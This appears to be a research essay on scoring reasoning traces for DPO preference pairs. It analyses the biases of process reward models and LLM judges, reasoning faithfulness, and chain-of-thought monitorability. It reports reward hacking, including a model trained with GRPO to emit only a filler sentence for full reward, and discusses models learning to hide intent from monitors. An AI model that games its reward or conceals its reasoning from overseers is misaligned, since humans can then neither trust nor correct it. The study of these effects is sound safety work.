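A process score can depend on how an argument proceeds, on its content, or on both. How it proceeds covers the order of its steps, whether each step follows from earlier ones and bears on the question, and whether the model checks its work. Its content is the facts, premises and values that the steps assert. A scorer that ignores content will reward a coherent argument from a false premise. Scoring content can catch the false premise, but the ranking may then reflect the scorer's own opinions or knowledge of the answer.

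### Why process alone is not enough

Suppose one response simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes without comment. Another first states the rule that any digit both above and below the line cancels, and then applies it. Only the rule is false in the second response. Each step follows from the one before, so the argument is what logicians call valid, which means its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were.

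A scorer that looked only at process would mark down the silent striking-out and pass the one with the rule, although both make the same mistake. On the severity scale from the AIME jury study, the stated rule is the worse defect, because it would carry over to other problems. Almost any bad inference can be made valid by adding a premise that licenses it, so DPO on purely process-based labels could teach a model to state its false rules instead of dropping them. In mathematics, at least, the scorer has to check what the reasoning says.

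When a scorer judges what the reasoning says, its own beliefs can affect the score. If a problem asks for the sum of the natural numbers below 5, one response may add 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 while another leaves out the 0, and both get 10. Mathematicians differ on whether 0 is a natural number, but a scorer trained mostly on texts that start from 1 may mark the first response as wrong. If such conventions decide the labels of many pairs, the model learns the scorer's conventions, even though the labels are meant to reflect reasoning quality.

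Knowing the answer harms a judge's scoring in a different way. The physics study suggests that the judge may approve both traces in a pair simply because they reach that answer.

### Scoring a solution without its question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the input affect the scores of four open reward models for mathematics. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, changed its numbers, or cut half of the solution's steps. They then measured how much the scores changed and how well each reward model still picked a correct solution from several samples.

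Removing the question generally changed the scores least. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks for two combinations of solver and reward model. A PRM with 1.5 billion parameters scored the Qwen solutions, and an outcome-trained reward model with 8 billion scored the Llama solutions.

| What the reward model received | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
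| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of the steps | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Another problem's question and full solution | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the problem. The results partly support this. When the question is removed, the reward model for the Llama solutions still produces 7.4 of its 10.4 points of improvement, so most of its information comes from the solution alone.

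But a solution usually repeats the facts it uses. A scorer that never receives the question can still reconstruct most of it from a trace that begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back". Reward models also seem to score solutions partly on consistency with the question, since swapping the question removed the whole improvement for the Llama solutions (bottom row).

A scorer can detect some faults in same-answer pairs only if it uses the question. The trace that adds manatees instead of salivary glands is coherent and still gets the right total, so a scorer that judges the trace mainly by its internal consistency will pass it. For word problems, a developer should test a scorer by having it score traces that use the wrong quantity, both with and without the question. If the two sets of scores are about the same, the scorer can't be trusted to catch misreadings.

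### Rewording a trace and corrupting it

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested PRMs with edits that changed only the wording, which should leave the score unchanged, and edits that damaged the reasoning or its fit to the question, which should lower it. They had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions and used a mix of automatic and manual checks to confirm that each edit did what they intended.

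One of the PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for false steps, and a trace's score is its lowest step score. The other, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, estimates the chance of success, and a trace's score is the score of its last step. The table shows the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
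| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added to the trace | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

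Rewording a trace hardly changes its score from either PRM. This is useful for same-answer pairs, since two samples from one model often differ mainly in wording. Both PRMs do much worse on damaged traces. Substituting a solution to an entirely different problem lowered the score by only 0.32 with the Qwen PRM and 0.20 with the Skywork PRM.

Tiwari and colleagues say that the two PRMs fail on different corruptions, but their averages don't fit the details they give. They say the Skywork PRM reliably penalises swapped questions and the Qwen PRM largely misses them, yet the Qwen PRM's scores fell further on average. They also say in one place that the Qwen PRM misses false assumptions, although its scores fell by an average of 0.78 on those traces. The study is good evidence that both PRMs miss many corrupted traces, but it doesn't establish which PRM misses which corruption.

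The added assumption is the edit closest to a same-answer pair. In the paper's example, the edit inserts "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" and the trace then continues as before, so the answer can stay the same. The Skywork PRM's score changed little, roughly as its definition implies, since an unused assumption doesn't lower the chance of success. The Qwen PRM is meant to find false steps, and its score usually changed a lot. This is another reason to prefer a scorer of step validity for labelling same-answer pairs.

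Changing the numbers in the question is a fairer test of the Skywork PRM, because it usually makes the old answer wrong. The PRM's scores for the original traces should have dropped to nearly zero, but they fell by only 0.45 on average. Some traces may have scored low already, which would limit how far their scores could fall.

### Training on the score alone

The same researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The PRM score was the only reward, with no separate check of the answers.

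With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy dropped to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no false step, so the PRM did not penalise it.

A model of this size can barely solve AIME problems, so a large rise in accuracy was unlikely. The PRMs failed by giving such high scores to wrong or empty solutions.

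Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to the 2025 AIME and scored them again to see what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, while the trained model's averaged 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

The researchers attribute that 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. The 57% is the part of the gain that didn't depend on exact wording, and it shouldn't be taken for better reasoning, because accuracy had hardly moved. They report no results for reworded solutions from the untrained model, so some of the 43% may be an effect of rewording in general.

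They conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. This seems to conflict with their own finding that rewording barely changes a score. However, they measured that stability on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and the 43% on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The texts also differ. When GPT-4o rewords an ordinary solution, the result is about as fluent as the original, so a stable score shows only that the PRM scores similarly fluent versions about the same. GRPO, by contrast, searched for and found wording that scored unusually well.

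A direct test of the fluency claim would score correct solutions written in broken English or bare notation, and none of the eight edits produces such solutions. The experiments do support the claim that the scores are stable under casual rewording and can be exploited during training.

### What carries over to DPO

As with padding, a model trained on a fixed set of pairs can't search for text that the scorer overrates. Checking the answers also helps, because same-answer pairs then exclude responses that only promise to solve the problem and never give an answer, as well as elaborate solutions that reach the wrong answer.

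A scorer's preference for a style can still affect which pairs are made. Suppose the scorer adds 0.17 to elaborate solutions. With a score margin δ of 0.1, two equally sound solutions in different styles become a pair, with the elaborate one chosen. With δ = 0.3 they don't, but the bonus can still eliminate a useful pair. Without the bonus, a plain, sound solution at 0.80 and an elaborate, flawed one at 0.45 would be paired. The bonus raises the flawed solution to 0.62, leaving a gap of only 0.18, so the pair is dropped.

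Resampling over several rounds brings back the search for high-scoring text. Each round scores responses from the model trained in the previous round, so the responses gradually adapt to the scorer. If 20% of the solutions are elaborate at the start and each round doubles the odds that a solution is elaborate, the share is 33% after one round, 50% after two and 80% after four. The answer check protects accuracy but doesn't stop this drift in style.

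A developer can watch for this drift by rewording a sample of the chosen responses in every round and scoring them again. If rewording lowers the scores more each round, the scorer is increasingly rewarding wording. Retraining the PRM between rounds, as Tu and colleagues did, may help, provided the source of the new labels doesn't favour the same wording as the old PRM.

### Formatting, length and authorship

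LLM judges respond to presentation far more than these PRMs did. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted with markdown headings, bullet points and bold type and the other in plain prose. Other pairs contained a response and a version of it expanded to about 2.8 times its length. The right verdict for every pair was a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer response, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

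| Judge | Markdown | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

To test whether markdown is actually easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judge models preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer can easily control for formatting by stripping it from every trace before scoring.

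Evidence conflicts on whether length affects judges' verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including several from spring 2026, and found almost no correlation (at most about 0.01) between a verdict and the difference in length. The 21 include all five judges in the table, even Llama 3.3 70B, so newer models don't explain the disagreement.

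Norman and colleagues tested ordinary chat responses, which vary in quality as well as length, while Soumik added padding and kept the content the same. A judge could favour the padded version of two otherwise equal responses even if its judgements correlate little with length overall. Same-answer pairs are closer to Soumik's padded pairs because their responses are often nearly equal in quality, so a low correlation on chat data is weak evidence that a judge won't favour padding in them.

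Judges may also favour their own text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. The study counted how often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion, and divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs of unrelated models. On the coding benchmark, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5 and between 0.8 and 6 for the other eleven judges. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on that benchmark, with 97% of verdicts right, so its ratio reflects fairly few mistakes that were much more frequent on its own outputs. The bias was clearly worse when judges compared two responses than when they checked criteria one by one.

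Hiding who wrote a response may not remove a judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8% of it. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappears in blind evaluation and that labels such as "self" and "other" alone shift the scores. Their judges assessed selections instead of free text, which removes most traces of the writer's style. Both results make sense if judges prefer text that resembles their own, whether or not they recognise its author. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that the effect is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own responses because they are better.

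A judge's bias toward one author can't affect which response it prefers when the same model writes both responses in a pair. The bias becomes a problem again if the chosen and rejected responses come from different models, or if one model writes the responses, judges them and then trains on the result. In the second case, the model would drift toward its own preferences with each round. A judge from a different model family is safer.

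### An unusual proof and a terse one

Two sound arguments show that a knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches. The usual one is to add up the rounds: 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. A less usual one is that each match eliminates one player, and 63 players have to lose.

A score based on typical text would probably favour adding up the rounds, because more solutions do that, and so would a judge whose reference solution adds them up. But counting losers is arguably better, because it works just as easily for 37 players, while adding up the rounds then requires keeping track of who sits out.

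One way to test a method without relying on how familiar it looks is to change the numbers in the problem, have a model apply the same method, and check the new answer. Counting losers to find the number of matches in a knockout tournament gives 36 for 37 players, which is correct. Simplifying 13/23 by striking out the shared digit gives 1/2, which is wrong. The test can miss faults, because a bad method may still give the right answer by luck after one change of numbers, but it is unlikely to penalise a proof just for being unusual. Another safeguard is to require the judge to quote the step it marks as false or unsupported, and to drop the pair if people can't see anything wrong with that step.

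Terse solutions are harder to score. An expert asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers might write only that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², so the answer is 10,000. A longer response pairs 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on, which makes 50 pairs of 200. A scorer that rates completeness will rate the longer response higher. If it doesn't recognise the formula, it may score the expert's answer as a lucky guess.

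In *Reward Under Attack*, PRM scores hardly changed when GPT-4o made traces more concise, but those edits cut redundant words and left every step in place. The result is therefore little evidence of how PRMs would score a solution that skips the derivation. One option is to have a model expand the terse solution without changing its method and then score the expansion. If no fault turns up, the original was probably sound. This works for calculations with a well-known formula, but less well for proofs, because the model may fill a real gap without pointing it out.

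A developer who wants longer or shorter solutions should use an explicit rule about length instead of building that preference into the soundness score.

### One verdict from different values

In moral questions, the recommendation corresponds to the answer. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, includes a scenario in which an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Suppose two responses advise against it, one because false reports violate a duty of honesty, whatever the consequences, and the other because they would misdirect medicine and cause more deaths.

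The two responses reach the same verdict, and their arguments may be equally coherent. If a scorer consistently prefers one kind of argument, DPO will train the model to favour duties or consequences without anyone having decided that it should. A judge can fairly ask for support for the claim that more people would die, because that claim is factual, but the claim that honesty binds regardless of the outcome is a value judgement. A scorer for such pairs should check the facts and whether the verdict follows, without scoring the values. If nothing else separates the responses, the developer should drop the pair.

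Scoring reasoning separately from values is difficult, even in a benchmark built to assess the reasoning process. Moral philosophers and other experts wrote roughly 23,000 criteria for the 1,000 scenarios in *MoReBench*. Only 37% of the criteria concern clear or logical reasoning, while 39% concern which moral considerations a response identifies and 24% concern whether its advice is helpful and harmless. A response can therefore lose marks for not mentioning honesty, even if it reasons well about lives saved.

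The researchers tested whether their criteria favour particular conclusions. For 30 scenarios, experts wrote one strong argument for a randomly assigned conclusion, and other experts wrote a strong argument for the opposite one. The two sets of arguments had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.56). But this is a weak test because the assignment was random, so criteria that strongly favoured one side in every scenario would have raised both averages about equally. Comparing the two arguments within each scenario would be more informative. It would also help to test arguments that share a conclusion but differ in their values, since that is the case that matters for same-answer pairs.

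Rewards can teach a model values. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used 680 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who judges acts by duties) and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time. The researchers then used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion parameters, rewarding it for choosing the action that fits one of these frameworks and for reasoning in that framework's terms. On dilemmas it hadn't seen, the model's score for alignment with the chosen framework, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

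They did this deliberately and rewarded decisions as well as reasoning. An unnoticed bias in a process score would have a weaker effect, but it would work the same way.

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the *MoReBench* criteria themselves as a reward. To save money, the researchers trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. The best method raised a Qwen model's score from 0.37 to 0.67. High-scoring moral responses were more alike than high-scoring maths solutions, so the researchers conclude that moral reasoning doesn't need training methods that preserve diversity. But the responses may be alike because the criteria or the judge reward one kind of answer. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the general scenarios, but only 69% of those that require reasoning within a specified moral theory, where values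 differ most openly.

A developer can test directly whether a scorer favours arguments from duties or arguments from consequences. People write 40 pairs of equally good arguments, one of each kind, with both arguments in a pair supporting the same verdict. The developer then counts how often the scorer prefers each kind. If either kind wins at least 30 times, chance is a poor explanation, because a scorer with no preference would produce a split that lopsided about once in 450 tries.

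### Checks to run on a scorer

A developer can detect most of the failures above before labelling any pairs by running quick tests on a few hundred traces with correct answers.

The effect of rewording shows how large δ needs to be. In the table of edits, when GPT-4o rephrased traces, the changes in the Skywork PRM's score had a standard deviation of 0.05. If the changes to two traces are independent, the change in the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A gap of 0.05 would then reverse about a quarter of the time, while a gap of 0.3 almost never would.

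The next test is to corrupt one step and leave the correct answer in place. It needs several kinds of corruption, such as a false rule, an unfounded assumption and a wrong quantity, because a scorer that detects one kind may miss another. The share of corrupted traces that score at least δ below their originals is more useful than the average drop, which can be large even when half the scores don't change.

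To check for length bias, the developer should count how often the chosen response in the finished pairs is the longer one. *RRM* (2024) notes that if 80% of the winning responses are longer, a reward model can be 80% accurate just by counting tokens. The scorer should also stay accurate on pairs where the sounder response is shorter.

Researchers can test how much the answer influences the scorer by removing the final answer and any earlier line that states the same result, then scoring the traces again. If many pairs change order, the original scores depended on more than the reasoning.

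A second scorer of a different kind can catch some of the remaining errors. If a PRM and an LLM judge each order 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and order 94% of those correctly. The gain shrinks as their errors overlap and vanishes if they make the same mistakes, so judges from one family are a poor choice. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

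Running the same judge twice does not replace using a second scorer. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured whichever response was in a particular position. Even when two scorers must agree, both may mark down an unusual proof, so the pairs they reject are worth checking.

The last check is to have people read a random sample of pairs without knowing which response the scorer preferred. With 200 pairs and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. For verdicts on single traces, raw agreement can be very misleading. If 16% of correct-answer traces contain an error, as in the physics study, a scorer that passes everything agrees with the annotators 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

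$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the scorer that passes everything, both are 0.84 and kappa is 0.

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) gives an example of what a developer can miss by relying on one automatic judge. Yin trained models to refuse causal claims that the evidence doesn't support, and trained one of them on scrambled data as a placebo. The automatic judge marked 56.2% of the placebo model's responses as correct, while raters who didn't know which model had written each response marked 5.0% as correct. Those raters were also language models, so no human checked the lower figure either.

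The properly trained model refused unsupported claims 100% of the time, up from 25%, yet it almost never checked a number or calculation along the way. The raters received only the final segments, so they could not have noticed this. It took a separate count of these checks to reveal it. An audit of reasoning pairs should therefore cover the whole trace, and annotators should record whether the model actually checked anything or only wrote that it had.

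## Whether the written reasoning should be trained on at all

A model can write that it has checked a sum even though the check had no effect on its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning produced the answer, and a scorer that reads only the text can't measure it. Researchers who want to use the written reasoning to oversee models disagree about whether to train on it.

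### Sound reasoning that did no work

16/64 probably appears often enough in many models' training data that they can answer 1/4 at once. Such a model may write out the division by 16 but give an answer it would have given anyway, so its solution is sound but unfaithful. Another model may write that it strikes out the sixes and actually get its answer that way, so its solution is faithful but unsound. If these two solutions form a same-answer pair, the sound but unfaithful one is the chosen response.

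DPO does not correct this, because its loss depends on how probable each text is and not on how the model arrived at the answer. After training, the model writes the division more often. It may now rely on the division, or it may only be more likely to write it before an answer it already had.

If the loss includes the answer, training changes how the answer depends on the reasoning, but not usefully. It makes the model less likely to write 1/4 after striking out the sixes, even though 1/4 follows from that working. A test that swapped the traces would then show that the answer depended more on the reasoning, but only because of this change. Masking the answer avoids this, but then nothing in the loss directly trains the link between reasoning and answer.

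### Two measures of what the reasoning contributes

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure the link in two ways. For the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut a trace off after each token and force the model to answer. They then compare the probability of its final answer at that point, $p_k$, with the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens, $p_T$:

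$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli($p$) is a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. Suppose a model gives the answer 1/4 a probability of 0.60 until the last fifth of its trace and 0.99 from then on. The divergence between 0.60 and 0.99 is 0.21, so the CIR is 0.16. If the probability had been 0.97 from the start, the CIR would be 0.003, because the probability would hardly have changed during the trace.

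To measure the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A low SR means the trace is too vague to follow without the question. A high SR is weaker evidence, since a trace can skip steps and still point to one answer.

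Neither measure detects unsound reasoning. The striking-out has the same CIR as the division if the probability of 1/4 rises at the same point in both traces, and a verifier that follows either trace literally will reach 1/4. CIR also rises when a model delays its answer. If filler doubled the part of the trace before the decisive step, the CIR in the example would rise from 0.16 to 0.18. Longer traces had higher CIR in the study, with a correlation of 0.7 for the smallest model, though real working also makes traces longer.

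### What happens when only the answer counts

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt, as its trace.

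The researchers suspected that the models didn't need to reason on these tasks, so they trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one ended high, training with reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, by contrast, training on the answer alone raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. So outcome rewards don't always weaken the link between reasoning and answer, but they seem to leave it weak when the model can do the task without the reasoning.

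That is awkward for same-answer pairs. Problems the model solves on all eight attempts yield the most pairs, and many of them are probably easy enough for it to answer without writing out its reasoning. Training on these pairs may mainly teach the model to write better explanations of answers it already has.

### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on a few traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini before the reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, and they left the answers out of the fine-tuning. The values at the end of reinforcement learning were roughly:

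| Traces used for fine-tuning | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without fine-tuning to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This is the most encouraging result for training on reasoning text, because the model learned from the text of good traces and its answers came to depend more on what it wrote. But the analogy with DPO is loose, because the traces came from a stronger model, so the smaller one may have learned how to do the tasks from them, and because reinforcement learning followed.

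The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta_{\text{CIR}}\,\text{CIR}$$

With a weight of 1, each reward raised its own measure and generally the other one, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces with a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. They did not run a similar check for CIR and delay.

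### Building pairs from faithfulness

DPO can also use this kind of signal. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used pairs of reasoning chains, with one chain preferred, to train the part of their system FRODO that writes the reasoning. The loss has the usual DPO form but compares only the chains, which has the same effect as masking the answer.

On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions, FRODO's reasoning scored much higher than that of three baselines on leakage-adjusted simulatability. This score measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer, corrected for explanations that simply give the answer away, so it is closer to SR than to CIR. An observer may predict the answer perfectly from an explanation that the model wrote after answering, so the result is better evidence that the reasoning was informative than that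 the model used it.

A developer could build same-answer pairs from CIR in a similar way. Suppose one response to the 16/64 problem opens with "This is 1/4" and then gives the division, while another divides first and concludes with 1/4. Both are sound, so a soundness score would rate them equally. CIR would favour the second, because in the first the answer is fixed after a few words. This preference is reasonable, but a model could satisfy it by delaying an answer it already has. It seems safer to use CIR to discard problems on which every trace has a CIR near zero than to label pairs with it.

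Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). The method needs neither labels nor a monitor to judge the reasoning. They tested it on three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without such damage, it also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

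### The case for supervising each step

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, made an early case for training on reasoning. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum from those trained end to end on final results to those built from steps that people can understand and supervise directly.

One of its examples is an adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns to choose actions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based adviser learns to choose actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools. An intermediate system might imitate human choices but use an opaque predictor to decide among several that look equally good.

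Ought gives two reasons to prefer the process-based end. First, some tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, have no outcome to train on, or none that arrives in time. Second, a powerful system trained on outcomes may find ways to game the measure, with catastrophic results in the worst case. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The supervisor considers where a step may lead when judging it, but training doesn't reward the step for what happens later.

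Same-answer pairs fall between the two extremes. An answer checker first removes the responses with wrong answers, then a person or a scorer ranks the reasoning in the rest. This avoids rewarding a bad argument for reaching the right answer, which is part of what Ought wants. It doesn't help with forecasting or policy, where nobody can check the answer first.

Lightman and colleagues made the related argument that, in mathematics, supervising each step rewards a model for following a process people endorse, while supervising the outcome may reward a process they would reject. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which presents their results, suggests that the method could be "both more performant and more aligned" if the results hold outside mathematics. But the experiments used the process reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the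 model that wrote them, so they support the claim about performance better than the claim about alignment.

Both arguments assume that the written steps produce the result. A developer can arrange this by running each step separately and passing only its written output to later steps. A model that writes the whole trace itself has access to the question throughout, so it can reach the answer without using the written steps. Approving every premise in such a trace controls the computation only to the extent that the trace is faithful.

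### The case for leaving it alone

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) want to preserve the ability to oversee models by reading their reasoning. When a model reasons in ordinary language, people or other models can check the reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. The researchers accept that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and they think the opportunity to use it could easily be lost. They recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intent.

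A rough trace may be more useful for oversight than a polished one. Abandoned attempts and doubts show a reader how the model came to its answer, and training with a scorer that rewards clarity or penalises every false step will tend to remove them. About a third of the errors that Yeadon and colleagues found in reasoning that reached correct answers were exploratory or later repaired.

OpenAI now recommends that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, although it published the alignment argument for process supervision in 2023. The recommendation, which The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is one of the early guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026. OpenAI expects to revise these guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning.

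OpenAI already had a policy against grading reasoning when it discovered that graders had read the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agrees with the analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. This suggests that some grading of reasoning can be harmless, although OpenAI still expects enough of it to make models harder to monitor.

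Monitoring may become harder whether or not developers train on the written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that it will get harder as models become more capable. The paper looks at two imperfect indicators: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes there. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raise the first, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise the second. This could be a reason for developers to protect readable reasoning while they still have it, or to give up less for it because they can't count on it for long.

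### A solution for the reader and the reasoning before it

Much of the disagreement disappears for models that write private reasoning before responding to the user, as many current reasoning models do. The response may contain a full solution, and the log probability of the whole output is then the sum of separate terms for the private reasoning $u$, the solution $z$ and the answer.

A developer can have the scorer read $z$, apply the loss to $z$, and have a monitor read $u$. This makes sense even if the solution isn't faithful. A mathematician may find a formula by trying small cases and then publish a proof by induction, and readers can check the proof without knowing how its author found the formula.

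The developer has to mask the private reasoning $u$ in the loss as well as hide it from the scorer. If the loss covers the whole output, the private reasoning that came before high-scoring solutions becomes more probable, whatever it contained. GRPO has the same effect when one reward applies to every token of a response. Even with masking, training on solutions can change the private reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both texts.

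Some evidence suggests that models treat their written reasoning and their final output differently. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, but the same models followed instructions about their final output 38% to 69% of the time.

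This gap may not last. The March study found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced control over the reasoning more than tenfold, but OpenAI's later work found that reinforcement learning can increase that control. So can training on model-generated data, which includes DPO on a model's own samples. A developer can measure this control before and after training on pairs.

The separation doesn't settle every case:

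- Many of the models in DPO experiments, such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, write only one trace. Scoring it means scoring everything a monitor could read. For a small model that solves maths problems this costs little, since there is hardly any misbehaviour to look for. It matters more for an agent like *CoME*, which acts on a phone.
- The two texts may disagree. A model could strike out the sixes in private and present the division to the reader, and the pair would reward the presentation. Comparing the texts would reveal this, but if the comparison decided which response to prefer, the private reasoning would be part of the score again. It is better to keep such comparisons for audits.
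- Some solutions can't stand on their own. A reader of policy advice can't check it like a proof and may rely on the stated reasons being the real ones. These are the tasks for which Ought most wanted to supervise the process, and they are also where unfaithful reasoning would mislead people most.

The last case is a real conflict, because a developer who trains the stated reasons to look sound can't assume that they are the model's actual reasons. To check, the developer needs private reasoning that hasn't been trained on.

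### Whether fixed pairs are safer

DPO on a fixed set of pairs puts less pressure on the reasoning than online training does, because the model can't try out new text on the scorer and the developer can read the pairs before using them. But it pushes in the same direction. If something appears less often in the chosen traces than in the rejected ones, training makes it rarer.

The formula for the optimum of DPO gives a rough estimate of how much training can change the written reasoning. Suppose that 40% of a model's traces contain an abandoned attempt, and that the scorer rates tidy traces higher, so the share is 30% among the chosen responses and 50% among the rejected ones. With $\beta = 1$, the share falls to 22% after one round of training and to 11% after a second round with the same imbalance. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls almost to zero after one round, although real training usually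 stops well short of the optimum. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model now makes fewer false starts or only writes fewer of them down.

OpenAI's guideline doesn't cover this kind of training, but the reason behind it applies to any pairs whose scorer reads private reasoning. A developer could measure how strongly it applies by training one model with the private reasoning in the loss and another with it masked, then testing how well a monitor predicts what each model does on unrelated tasks.

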